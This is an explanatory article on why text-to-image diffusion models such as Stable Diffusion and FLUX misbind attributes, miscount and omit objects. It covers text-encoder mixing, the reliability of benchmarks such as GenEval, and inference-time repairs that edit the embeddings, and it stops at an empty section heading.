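# Why text-to-image models swap attributes, miscount and drop objects: mechanisms and inference-time repairs

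## How a text-to-image model reads a prompt, and three ways it goes wrong

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many of the best-known ones, such as Stable Diffusion from Stability AI and FLUX from Black Forest Labs, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. The pictures can look like photographs and still not match the prompt. A model may color the wrong object red, draw five suitcases when the prompt specifies three, or leave an object out. Researchers disagree about which stage of the process causes these errors.

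### From words to vectors

Given the prompt "a red car and a green bench", a text-to-image model first uses a text encoder to turn the words into lists of numbers (vectors) for the image generator. Early Stable Diffusion models use the text encoder of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo et al., 2024) describes the encoder's steps. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed dictionary. A lookup table then supplies a vector for each number. At this point "red" has the same vector whatever word is next to it. The vectors then go through a transformer, a network whose layers pass information between tokens. The transformer outputs text embeddings, one vector per token, which now depend on other tokens too.

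CLIP's text encoder uses a causal mask, so each token's embedding can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The embedding of "car" can therefore contain information about "red", but the embedding of "red" contains nothing about "car". The embedding of "bench" can contain information about everything before it, including the red car. If the prompt named the bench first, the car's embedding could instead contain information about the bench's colour.

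CLIP always processes 77 positions. The example's seven words and the start and end markers fill nine of them, and padding tokens fill the other 68. CLIP doesn't mask the padding, so the padding takes in information from the words before it. Yu and colleagues blanked out embeddings and regenerated the pictures. Blanking a single embedding did not change the overall content unless it was the start marker's. Blanking word embeddings changed the picture far more than blanking the same number of padding embeddings, and padding mattered less the further it was from the words.

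The encoder of T5, a language model from Google, has no causal mask. Each token takes information from the whole prompt, so the embedding of "red" can reflect that the next word is "car". Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 combine two CLIP encoders with T5, and FLUX.1 combines one CLIP encoder with T5 (Shin, Hwang et al., 2025, *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*). Some newer systems use a general language model instead. FLUX.2 [klein], which *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) examines, takes its embeddings from Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. These models learn by predicting the next token, so they have a causal mask like CLIP's text encoder, but they are trained on far more text than CLIP was.

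### From noise to picture

The embeddings steer a second network, the denoiser. It usually works on a latent, a compressed version of the image that a separate decoder expands into pixels. Some earlier systems, including Google's first Imagen, worked directly on pixels. Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025) write in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* that latent models spread because working on pixels took so much computation.

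Generation begins with a latent of pure random numbers, the starting noise, which a number called the seed determines. At each step the denoiser receives the current latent, the text embeddings and the position in the schedule, and it estimates how the latent should change. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 learn this from straight lines between pictures and noise. Write z₀ for the latent of a training picture, ε for random noise, and t for a number between 0 and 1. The mixture at t is

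z(t) = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε

and the network learns to estimate the direction ε − z₀ from the mixture and the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts at t = 1 and moves a little way against the estimated direction, over and over; Shin and colleagues use 28 steps in their timings. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. Another seed gives another picture, and sometimes a correct one where the first was wrong.

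Most systems also exaggerate the prompt's influence at every step, with a technique called classifier-free guidance. The denoiser makes one estimate with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program combines them as

v = v(empty) + w·(v(prompt) − v(empty)).

At w = 1, this equals the estimate with the prompt. *Same Layout, Different Count* sets w to 4 in its tests of FLUX.2 [klein], which multiplies the difference by four. Guidance generally brings pictures closer to the prompt, but it enlarges whatever difference the embeddings make, even if they have the colours swapped.

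### Where words meet image regions

The denoiser takes in the text through attention, an operation with a compact formula:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Learned matrices turn the vectors of text tokens and image regions into queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V). Roughly, a query encodes what kind of information is relevant to a position, a key encodes what kind a token contains, and a value is the information itself. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of query and key. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, keeps them from growing with d. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying the weights by V gives a weighted sum of the values for each query.

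Suppose one image region has a score of 2 for "green", 1 for "bench" and 0 for "red", ignoring the other tokens. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the region takes most of its information from "green". A token's weights across all image regions make up its attention map, which can be displayed as a picture of where that word has influence.

Stable Diffusion 1 and its larger successor SDXL denoise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent and then enlarges it again. In its cross-attention layers, the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text. Information passes only from text to image, so the text encoder's embedding of "bench" stays the same through every layer and step. Separate self-attention layers pass information among the image regions.

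Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), which joins text and image tokens into one sequence and applies attention to the whole sequence. Shin and colleagues report that the medium version of Stable Diffusion 3 has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, 77 from CLIP and 256 from T5. They divide the matrix of attention scores into four blocks, according to whether the queries and keys come from the image or the text. The block with image queries and image keys acts much like a U-Net's self-attention and captures the layout. The block with image queries and text keys acts like cross-attention and links words to image regions more precisely than SDXL does, though its maps are noisier in larger models. In the block with text queries and text keys, tokens mostly attend to themselves.

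The remaining block, text queries with image keys, has no counterpart in a U-Net. Through it the vector for "bench" changes while the picture is forming. A correct embedding can thus leave the text encoder and go wrong inside the denoiser, which is possible in a U-Net only on the image side. (The transformer by itself does not bring this about. PixArt-α has a transformer as denoiser and keeps ordinary cross-attention.)

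### The three failures

An attribute-binding failure occurs when an attribute in the prompt appears on the wrong object or spreads to several. Given the example prompt, a model might draw a green car beside a red bench, or make both red. Strong commercial systems still make this error, at least on unusual requests. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) shows an example in which Nano Banana Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image model, was asked for paisley-patterned Pyramids of Giza and spread the paisley across the whole picture.

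In object neglect, also called catastrophic neglect or concept omission, the model leaves out an object, so the picture has the red car but no bench. In a miscount, the objects appear but in the wrong number. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for several of these skills, gives the example of a prompt for three suitcases and two people that produces five suitcases and one person.

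Spatial errors are a separate kind of failure. If the prompt puts a bench to the right of a car and the model draws it to the left, every object, colour and number can still be correct. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) treats spatial relations as a separate skill from counting and from attribution, its term for the binding of attributes. Poor image quality is also a separate problem, since a car with melted wheels may satisfy the prompt completely.

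The failures are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. If a prompt asks for a green bench and the image has no bench, *SANEval* gives it zero for colour. A low attribute score may therefore reflect many cases of neglect.

### Scoring the pictures

Checking thousands of pictures by eye is slow, so most papers use other models to do it. The best-known benchmark of this type is *GenEval* (2023), by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt. It has 553 short prompts on single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts from two to four, positions, and colours on two objects. An object detector finds the objects in each picture, and CLIP classifies the colour inside each detected outline.

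*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared GenEval's automatic scores with 23,226 human judgments of images from eight models. At its release, GenEval agreed with people on 83% of images. For recent models, its scores have drifted well below the human ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, gets 75.4% from GenEval and 93.1% from people. One cause is that GenEval's object detector was trained on COCO, an older collection of photographs. In one case, it mistook a correctly placed toothbrush for a bird. The colour check also works poorly on objects with holes.

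GenEval's disagreement with human judgment varies by model, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. Qwen-Image scores six points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on GenEval, but people rate Gemini slightly higher. GenEval comparisons between recent models are therefore unsafe, including those in *Mage-Flow* (2026), where Nano Banana Pro scores 0.83 overall and Qwen-Image 0.87. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a repair method, reports a similar audit, in which GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 pictures that GenEval had failed. That figure is weaker evidence than the human study because the auditor was a model.

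T2I-CompBench, which Huang and colleagues also released in 2023, tests the binding of colours, shapes and textures, as well as relations between objects. Its extension, T2I-CompBench++, adds counting. To score attributes, it uses a question-answering model that answers a separate question about each object and its attribute in the image. Such models handle free wording and unusual objects better than a detector with a fixed vocabulary, but Pramanik and colleagues note that their answers depend on the wording of the question. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that their rank correlation with human judges is 0.57 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

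GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' proposed replacement, has 800 prompts, each broken into "atoms": objects, attributes, counts and relations. Its automatic measure, Soft-TIFA, uses a question-answering model to check each atom and records the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The arithmetic mean (AM) of these probabilities estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean (GM) is meant to track whether the whole picture is right, because one bad atom lowers it much more than it lowers the AM. GM is higher for the correct picture in 94.5% of comparisons between a correct picture and an incorrect one.

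GM gives partial credit to pictures that a person would fail, so it is not a pass rate. Three atoms at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have a geometric mean of 0.43. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image has a GM of 44.6 on GenEval 2, but human annotators found only 31.0% of its pictures fully correct.

Pramanik and colleagues found weaker agreement between benchmark scores and human ratings than Kamath and colleagues did. Four people rated 500 pictures from 1 to 5, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the scores from two older benchmarks, GenEval (−0.03) and T2I-CompBench++ (−0.02). *SANEval*'s own scorer reached 0.22, or 0.10 without rounding the average ratings. Part of the difference from Kamath and colleagues' results may come from using a five-point rating instead of a yes or no, but the raters agreed closely with one another.

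Human scoring also has weaknesses. Guo and colleagues had five graduate students count objects and passed a prompt if at least one of four pictures was right. Under that rule, a model that draws the right number one time in five would pass 59% of prompts, if the four attempts were independent. People also tire when counting objects in crowded pictures, though detectors do worse. *Same Layout, Different Count* reports that when prompts requested 12 to 30 objects, the detector SAM 3 found none of the requested objects in 39% of FLUX.2 [klein]'s pictures.

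### How often models fail now

The human scores that Kamath and colleagues collected on GenEval 2 separate the three failures most clearly. The figures are the percentage correct. Prompts name one to three different objects, and counts run from two to seven. In the last column, an image is correct only if every atom in the prompt is right.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Whole prompt |
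|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1 | 30.4 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| SDXL | 74.1 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 91.6 | 70.3 | 52.2 | 14.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 15.3 |
| Bagel | 92.9 | 75.9 | 55.6 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 31.0 |

The two best models show almost no neglect on prompts of this size, while FLUX.1-dev still drops more than one object in ten. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 omit more objects when the prompt contains more. FLUX.1-dev and the models ranked below it get attributes wrong in 9% to 32% of cases, and Kamath and colleagues trace many of these errors to prompts that give different attributes to different objects. Counting is the most common failure for every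 model in the table, and even the best models get about three in ten counts wrong.

Small error rates add up over a long prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gets 84.4% of all atoms right. If errors were independent, about 60% of its pictures for three-atom prompts would be entirely correct, and the annotators found 58%. For ten-atom prompts, the expected share is 18%, but they found 4%. This shortfall is consistent with objects interfering with one another but doesn't prove it, because longer prompts also contain more relations, which are hard for every model. Expanding the prompt before generating the image helps some models a lot. It raises the share of prompts that FLUX.1-dev gets entirely right from 15.3% to 29.5%. Qwen-Image reaches 35.8% this way, the best result in the study.

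*SANEval* tests six commercial models, including GPT Image 1, Seedream 3.0 and Imagen 4.0 Ultra. On its simpler prompts, they score 0.55 to 0.63 for colour, 0.43 to 0.50 for texture and only 0.25 to 0.35 for shape, so tests that use colour alone probably make binding look easier than it is. The counting scores, 0.52 to 0.61, are harder to interpret because a wrong number of objects earns half a point, while a missing object earns nothing. A score of 0.61 could mean anything from 22% exact counts, if no object is missing, to 61%, if every error is a missing object.

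Guo and colleagues tested 15 models dating from 2023 to 2025. Even under the generous four-attempt rule, the best model, Imagen 3, passed only 43% of requests for one to fifteen objects. Most models passed 60% to 80% of requests for up to five objects and 10% to 30% of those for six to ten. Large numbers remain a problem for commercial systems in 2026. *NumBench* (2026) gives the example of a request for 51 raccoons, which often yields far fewer.

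There is less human evidence for the newest models. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) counts errors over 48 detailed prompts and reports that miscounts are the most common departure from the prompt for both Gemini 3 Pro Image, with nine, and FLUX.2, with eight. On GenEval 2, *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports the highest recent score, a GM of 84.3, for a system that inspects and edits its own pictures with up to five calls to an image model per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6 in a single attempt. The 84.3 is an automatic score for a picture selected after revision, so it does not measure how often the image model gets the prompt right the first time.

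## The view that the text encoder mixes the objects before drawing begins

Because of CLIP's causal mask, the embedding of "bench" in "a red car and a green bench" may contain traces of "red" and "car" when it reaches the denoiser. Even a denoiser that works perfectly may then draw a reddish bench or a second car. Some researchers think this accounts for many wrong pictures. If they are right, correcting the embeddings once, before generation starts, could prevent these errors.

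Feng, He and colleagues (2022) made this argument about Stable Diffusion in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*. When the prompt asks for "a yellow apple and red bananas", the model tends to draw yellow bananas. Feng and colleagues suspect that the causal mask lets the embedding of "bananas" absorb "yellow" from earlier in the prompt. But the model may also draw yellow bananas because bananas in photographs are nearly always yellow. Ruling this out requires an experiment that changes only the embeddings. Most such experiments up to 2024 used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a single CLIP encoder, and their results apply only partly to newer models.

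### Moving embeddings between prompts

Feng and colleagues generated a picture from "a red apple" and then encoded a longer prompt, "a green bag and a red apple". They replaced embeddings in the first prompt with those of the same words in the longer one, and generated again from the same starting noise. The new picture had a solid green patch, although nothing in the shorter prompt is green. They conclude that "green" had leaked into the embedding of "red". The experiment shows that a word's embedding can carry a colour from elsewhere in the prompt into the picture, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

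Another example from Feng and colleagues is a yellow kitchen with black and white floor tiles. In Stable Diffusion's version, yellow spread to the floor. With cleaner embeddings, the yellow disappeared from the floor, even though the attention map of "yellow" still covered part of it. They infer that a stray attention map does little harm by itself. But they attribute a bear's beak-like mouth in another image to the attention map of "bird", which covered the mouth. So Feng and colleagues, who introduced the view that the text encoder mixes the objects, still attribute some errors to the denoiser.

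Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024), in *Magnet*, tested which embeddings carry the colour. They encoded objects with and without a colour word, such as "blue apple" and "apple", and combined embeddings from the two versions. When they used the end-of-text and padding embeddings from the version without the colour word, Stable Diffusion drew realistic pictures but ignored unusual colours, so the apple was not blue and the sheep was not black. Replacing only the noun's embedding had less effect. In these prompts, the end-of-text and padding embeddings seem to affect the colour more than the noun's embedding does. The paper supports this with example pictures but no count.

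Two objects may also mix most in the padding tokens. For a prompt with a bird and a car, the attention maps of the words "bird" and "car" did not overlap, while those of the padding tokens merged the two objects. CLIP's training may explain this, because it compares only the end-of-text embedding with the picture and so never directly corrects the word embeddings, which Stable Diffusion also uses. In the blanking experiments of Yu and colleagues, a word embedding mattered more than a padding embedding. The two findings are compatible because a short prompt has dozens of padding tokens, whose combined effect can still be large.

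Zhuang and colleagues also measured how far a colour word moves a noun's embedding, for 60 objects and seven colours. All seven colours move "chair" by similar amounts, but "black" and "white" move "sheep" by very different amounts. CLIP's embeddings thus reflect which combinations are common. This bias may explain some of what looks like mixing between two objects, and the yellow bananas could come from either the bias or mixing.

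### How often CLIP uses the wrong adjective

Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, replaced single examples with a measurement. An attention layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side. For each pair of tokens, they computed how much token j adds to token i in a given layer:

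contribution(i, j) = ‖Σₕ aₕ(i, j)·vₕ(j)·Wₕ‖

Here aₕ is the attention weight in head h, vₕ(j) is the value vector of token j, and Wₕ is the matrix that turns the head's output back into an embedding. The double bars mean the length of the resulting vector. The formula includes the value vectors because a token with a small attention weight can contribute more than a heavily weighted one if its value vector is large enough.

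The 780 colour prompts and 582 texture prompts came from T2I-CompBench and had the form "a green bench and a red car". Zarei and colleagues counted an error when "car" received more from "green" than from "red". In CLIP's last layer, this happened for 66% of the colour prompts and 70% of the texture prompts. For LLaMA 3, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model, the rates were 1.5% and 3.3%. T5 also made fewer errors than CLIP, although its count was stricter. T5 has no causal mask, so "bench" can also draw on "red", and they counted errors of that kind too.

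The last layer alone overstates how often CLIP misdirects attention. Across all layers, the error rate is 19% for colours and 21% for textures, so in most layers "car" takes more from "red" than from the wrong colour. Each layer adds its output to what the earlier layers produced, so an error in one layer doesn't necessarily corrupt the final embedding. Zarei and colleagues themselves call misdirected attention a minor source of failure.

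The comparison with LLaMA 3 also suggests that the causal mask alone doesn't explain the error, because LLaMA 3 has the same kind of mask and almost never makes it. The mask lets the encoding of "car" include information from "green", but the large weight CLIP gives to "green" probably has to do with its training.

### The advantage of being named first

Mixing could also cause a model to drop an object. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 400 prompts that each named two animals, such as "a cat and a dog". Of the resulting pictures, 46% showed only the first-named animal and 20% showed only the second. When they reversed the order and kept the same seeds, the animal now named first had the advantage, 47% to 22%. They attribute this to the text encoder mixing some of "cat" into "dog" but no "dog" into "cat", which gives the cat more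 influence overall.

They then changed the embeddings in several ways. The table gives the percentage of pictures with both animals or with only one. Most of the rest contain a blend of the two. Their detector classifies a picture as a blend when the outlines of both animals nearly coincide. People agreed with the detector's classification for 81% of pictures.

| Change, for "a cat and a dog" | Both | Only the cat | Only the dog |
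|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.25 | 46.00 | 20.00 |
| Hide all five words from the denoiser | 3.00 | 33.25 | 42.00 |
| Hide "a cat and" | 2.75 | 3.00 | 82.00 |
| Hide "and a dog" | 0.50 | 89.00 | 1.75 |
| Take "dog" from a prompt of its own | 7.00 | 44.00 | 30.25 |
| Remove all context from earlier words | 0.00 | 46.50 | 39.50 |

With all five words hidden, the denoiser receives only the start marker, the end-of-text token and the padding, yet it still draws at least one of the animals, or a blend, in 96% of cases. Padding evidently carries the content of the prompt, as Zhuang and colleagues found for colours. But the first animal, the cat, loses its advantage, and the dog comes out slightly ahead. This fits poorly with the idea that the cat dominates because its information accumulates along the sequence, since the padding comes last and should therefore favour the cat most.

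Replacing the embedding of "dog" with one from "a photo of a dog", a prompt with no cat in it, tests the mixing account more directly. As Chen and colleagues predicted, the bias toward the cat shrinks, from a ratio of 2.30 to 1.45, but pictures with both animals also become rarer. When they removed all the information that later tokens had taken from earlier ones, none of the pictures had both animals, and the attention maps for both centred on the middle of the picture. Some of the mixing therefore seems to help this model's denoiser draw two things in one scene, an effect that contamination alone doesn't explain.

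*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026), by contrast, reports that embeddings built independently for each token or word, with no information about neighbouring words, can guide unmodified image models even for prompts with attribute binding, spatial relations and numbers. The complete failure in Chen and colleagues' test may therefore be specific to Stable Diffusion 1.4 or to their way of removing the context. If independent embeddings work in general, the encoder's mixing matters less than both its critics and its defenders think.

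The disadvantage of later words also appears with newer CLIP encoders. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, connect it with the shape of the embeddings. They divide the absolute size of each entry in an embedding by the sum of all the sizes, which gives shares pⱼ that add up to one, and compute the entropy

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log d

where d is the number of entries. H is 1 if all entries have the same size and 0 if only one differs from zero. Attributes and objects that come later in a prompt have higher entropy, and concepts with higher entropy go missing more often. For nouns that occur in both positions, the later position adds only 0.0033 on average, but the increase is very consistent.

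Entropy also correlates with how close an embedding is to the average direction of all CLIP embeddings. Hong and colleagues tested whether that closeness matters by rotating embeddings without changing their length. Rotation toward the average raised the share of lost concepts from 27.3% to 35.7%, rotation away from it lowered the share to 22.3%, and random rotations of the same size barely changed it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the embeddings directly. But most of the losses remained after rotation away from the average, which suggests that the effect is limited.

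### What happens in the encoder's first layer

If the encoder mixes the objects, we can ask at which layer it does so. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used causal tracing to look for the layer that matters. They added random noise to the vector of the subject word so the picture no longer fit the prompt. Then they ran the encoder again and copied in one internal state from the run without noise. If the picture fit the prompt again, that state was enough to carry the missing information.

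The output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token was the only state in Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder that restored the picture, and it did so for objects, styles, colours and actions. Each colour prompt named only one object, as in "a red bowl", so Basu and colleagues could not test whether a colour ended up on the wrong object. They also left counting out of their main analysis because even the undamaged model often drew the wrong number.

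Instead of restoring a state, Hong and colleagues hid an attribute word from other tokens at one chosen layer. Doing this in the first layer raised the share of pictures that lost the concept by 58.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point in a middle layer. How far the embeddings moved does not explain the difference. Hiding words such as "a" and "and" in the first layer moved them 8.4 times as far as hiding the attribute did, but raised the share by only 1.5 points.

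Both experiments suggest that the attribute spreads to other tokens almost immediately, and that later layers do not make up for what the first layer misses. Neither shows that the first layer sends the attribute to the wrong noun, because a picture that loses its green is a different failure from one with a green car.

Hong and colleagues tested whether attention in the first layer separates correct pairs, such as "green" and "bench", from incorrect ones. Most of the separation they measured came from how close the words were. In the smaller of two CLIP encoders, a randomly chosen correct pair had a higher attention score than a randomly chosen incorrect pair 98% of the time. But an adjective usually stands next to its noun, and nearby tokens attract more attention whether or not they belong together. When they corrected for distance, the figure fell to 65%, where 50% is chance.

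*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) repeated the tracing on newer designs and found no single decisive state in SDXL, which has two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. It concludes that such a state exists only in models whose sole text encoder is a single CLIP encoder. The 2023 finding therefore cannot support a general account of text encoders. The newer result does not directly contradict Hong and colleagues' result, because blocking a layer can do great damage even if no single state is enough to undo other damage.

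### Repairs that edit the embeddings

Feng and colleagues' repair, Structured Diffusion, encodes each noun phrase separately. For the red car and green bench, a parser finds the two phrases, and CLIP encodes the whole prompt and then each phrase alone. The program makes one copy of the full sequence for each phrase and inserts the clean embeddings of that phrase at their proper positions. In cross-attention, it keeps the attention maps M from the full prompt and averages over the value matrices:

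output = M·(V₀ + V₁ + … + Vₖ)/(k + 1)

V₀ comes from the original sequence and the others come from the k copies. With two phrases, only one of the three versions contains the clean "bench", so two thirds of the average is as mixed as before.

The gains on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were small. On prompts with two coloured objects, human annotators found both objects with the right colours in 22.7% of pictures, up from 19.2%. On longer prompts, after Feng and colleagues removed the most similar fifth of the picture pairs, annotators preferred the repaired picture in 42% of comparisons and the original in 36%. Better colours accounted for only 14% of the preferences for the repaired picture, and fewer missing objects for 31%. In later tests, Zhuang and colleagues found better colours but slightly fewer objects, and Chen and colleagues found that the share of pictures showing both animals fell from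 14.5% to 7.0%.

Magnet, the repair of Zhuang and colleagues, leaves the padding alone, because nobody can pick a single object out of it, and shifts the noun instead. To obtain the shift toward green, the program subtracts the embedding of "bench" in "bench" from its embedding in "green bench". It obtains the shift toward red in the same way, and then computes

new bench = old bench + α·(shift toward green) − β·(shift toward red).

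In practice, the method averages the shifts over five similar nouns. Their strengths, α and β, depend on ω, the similarity between the first end-of-text embedding and the last padding embedding when CLIP encodes "green bench" alone: α = e^(0.6 − ω) and β = 1 − ω². At ω = 0.9, α is 0.74 and β is 0.19. At ω = 0.6, typical of a more unusual combination, they rise to 1 and 0.64. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the shift repaired binding much more than neglect. The share of drawn objects with the right colour rose from 59.1% to 74.0% in human judgments, while the share of requested objects that appeared rose only from 65.8% to 68.6%. Generation took 3% longer.

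Zarei and colleagues tried to correct CLIP's attention. In the last three layers, they lowered the attention score between "car" and "green" and raised the scores of the wanted pairs. The colour score on T2I-CompBench improved by only 2.93%. One would expect a larger gain if misdirected attention in those layers were the main cause of wrong colours, but they tuned the settings on just five prompts, which may have limited the gain. The change may also come too late in the encoder, given what Hong and colleagues found about the first layer.

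Another experiment by Zarei and colleagues had a far larger effect. They collected pictures that matched a prompt, froze the U-Net, and adjusted the embedding until the U-Net could best remove noise from those pictures. With the optimised embeddings, Stable Diffusion 1.4's colour score rose from 0.36 to 0.75, its texture score from 0.43 to 0.73 and its shape score from 0.36 to 0.59. The U-Net can therefore draw many combinations that it usually gets wrong. The method is impractical as a repair because it requires correct pictures in advance. The result also doesn't show whether CLIP's original embedding lacked the right binding or contained it in a form that the U-Net uses badly. They also chose the pictures with the same question-answering score they later used to judge the results, which probably inflates the gain.

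Chen and colleagues' repair pulls each object's embedding toward the one it has when the object is alone in a prompt, and pushes it away from the embeddings of the other words. It optimises both similarities together for up to 20 steps before generation. On the animal prompts, this cut the similarity between the two animals' embeddings by 37% and reduced the ratio between the first and second animal from 2.65 to 1.39. Although the embeddings were much less mixed, the share of pictures with both animals rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Chen and colleagues accept that the denoiser also contributes to the problem. When they combine their repair with methods that steer the denoiser's attention, the repair adds 1.0 to 4.5 points.

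TIE makes two edits. Against neglect, it subtracts from each later concept part of the average of the earlier ones. It then gathers each concept's embeddings together with the padding and amplifies the strongest directions among them, more so when the entropy is high. For binding, it moves "green" and "bench" toward each other:

new green = (1 − α)·green + α·bench

and likewise for "bench". A low attention score between the two in the first layer gives a larger α. Unrelated words such as "red" and "bench" move apart by a similar formula. So TIE adds mixing inside each phrase while it reduces mixing between phrases, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that removing all of it does harm.

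The next table compares the main gains. "Colour score" is T2I-CompBench's automatic score, from 0 to 1. In the rows for Chen and colleagues, the prompts describe coloured objects, but the detector checks only whether both objects are present.

| Repair | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Both objects, right colours | 19.2% | 22.7% |
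| Zhuang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Drawn objects with right colour | 59.1% | 74.0% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | SDXL | Colour score | 0.594 | 0.683 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Colour score | 0.784 | 0.791 |
| Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Both objects | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3 | Both objects | 68.4% | 76.3% |
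| Hong and colleagues | SDXL | Colour score | 0.594 | 0.700 |
| Hong and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Colour score | 0.784 | 0.794 |
| Hong and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Colour score | 0.777 | 0.783 |

Editing CLIP's embeddings clearly improves colours in models that rely on CLIP alone. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the same edits raise the score by 0.01 or less, a gain that might disappear with different seeds. Zarei and colleagues saw the same pattern with a small correction layer trained on CLIP's output, though the layer is not an inference-time repair because it adds trained weights. It raised the colour score from 0.58 to 0.78 on SDXL, but only from 0.816 to 0.821 on Stable Diffusion 3. The newer models start from a higher score and also receive T5's embeddings, which edits to CLIP do not change.

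Neglect may be a partial exception. Without Chen and colleagues' method, Stable Diffusion 3 still drew only the first-named object about twice as often as it drew only the second, and the method gained almost eight points there. That result dates from 2024 and was measured with one automatic detector.

### Why stronger encoders have not ended the errors

The main objection to this view is that the newer models Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev still get about three in ten attributes wrong, even though they include T5, which confuses adjectives less often than CLIP does. If CLIP's mixing were the chief cause, these models should bind attributes well.

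Unlike these models, which also contain CLIP, PixArt-α uses T5 alone. Its colour score in Zarei and colleagues' tests is still only 0.39 or 0.42, depending on the resolution, hardly better than Stable Diffusion 1.4's 0.38, so CLIP can't explain its low score. DeepFloyd, which also uses T5, scores 0.60 with its full-sized U-Net and 0.44 with a smaller U-Net in its first stage. Both versions use the same encoder, so the difference comes from the denoiser.

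Better encoders still help. ELLA connects a language model to Stable Diffusion 1.5 through a trained module and leaves the U-Net unchanged. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it drew both objects in 57% of pictures, compared with 24.5% for the original model. Some of the improvement may come from the module's training rather than from the language model. But like the optimised embeddings, the result shows that an unchanged U-Net can do much better with different input.

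*CCG Diffusion* (2026) also hints that the encoder affects which repairs work. It tested the same set of repairs on Stable Diffusion and on Sana, an image model whose text encoder is Google's language model Gemma. On Stable Diffusion, repairs that act on attention in the denoiser tended to contribute more, while on Sana a prefix that adds placement instructions to the prompt did. The paper suggests, as one possible reason, that Gemma can represent such instructions and CLIP cannot, but the two image models differ in many other ways.

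*ORCA* (2026) accepts the objection and revises the claim. It argues that the text encoder does preserve which attribute belongs to which object, but in a form suited to language modelling, and that training the denoiser does little to align this form with visual features. If so, the fault would lie between the encoder and the denoiser, and a better language model would not be enough to fix it. This differs considerably from the idea that the encoding of "bench" is already partly red before drawing begins. The revised claim could explain why T5 models fail, and is also compatible with the success of optimised embeddings, which the U-Net helps to select.

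*ORCA*'s own evidence is indirect. It trains image models to match features from a vision network, using the difference between T5 and CLIP embeddings as a guide, and reports that this improves binding more than ordinary training does. But the gains could come from the extra visual training signal, whether or not the text embeddings mix the objects. The models are also small (the one the paper highlights scores 0.291 on GenEval), so the explanation remains untested on the large systems that prompted it.

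## The view that words compete for the same regions of the image

In a U-Net, the text embeddings reach the picture through cross-attention, so a fault between the text encoder and the denoiser may well lie there. Even if the embeddings for "a red car and a green bench" are good enough, the picture could still go wrong because the regions that become the car attend to "green", or because the car takes over every region, leaving none for the bench. Polaczek, Kraicer and colleagues (2026), in *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models*, argue that attention makes such errors likely because it mixes information softly across the whole image and has no rule that reserves a place for each object.

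The embeddings often seem to contain enough information for a complete picture. In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) found that when a prompt named four objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew all of them in 27% of pictures and Stable Diffusion 2 in 31%. But with 11 seeds per prompt, at least one picture was complete for 80% of the prompts. The embeddings don't depend on the seed, so they were sufficient for those prompts. This doesn't show that attention caused the failures in the incomplete pictures, because the starting noise affects everything the denoiser computes.

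### How scores turn into blends and missing objects

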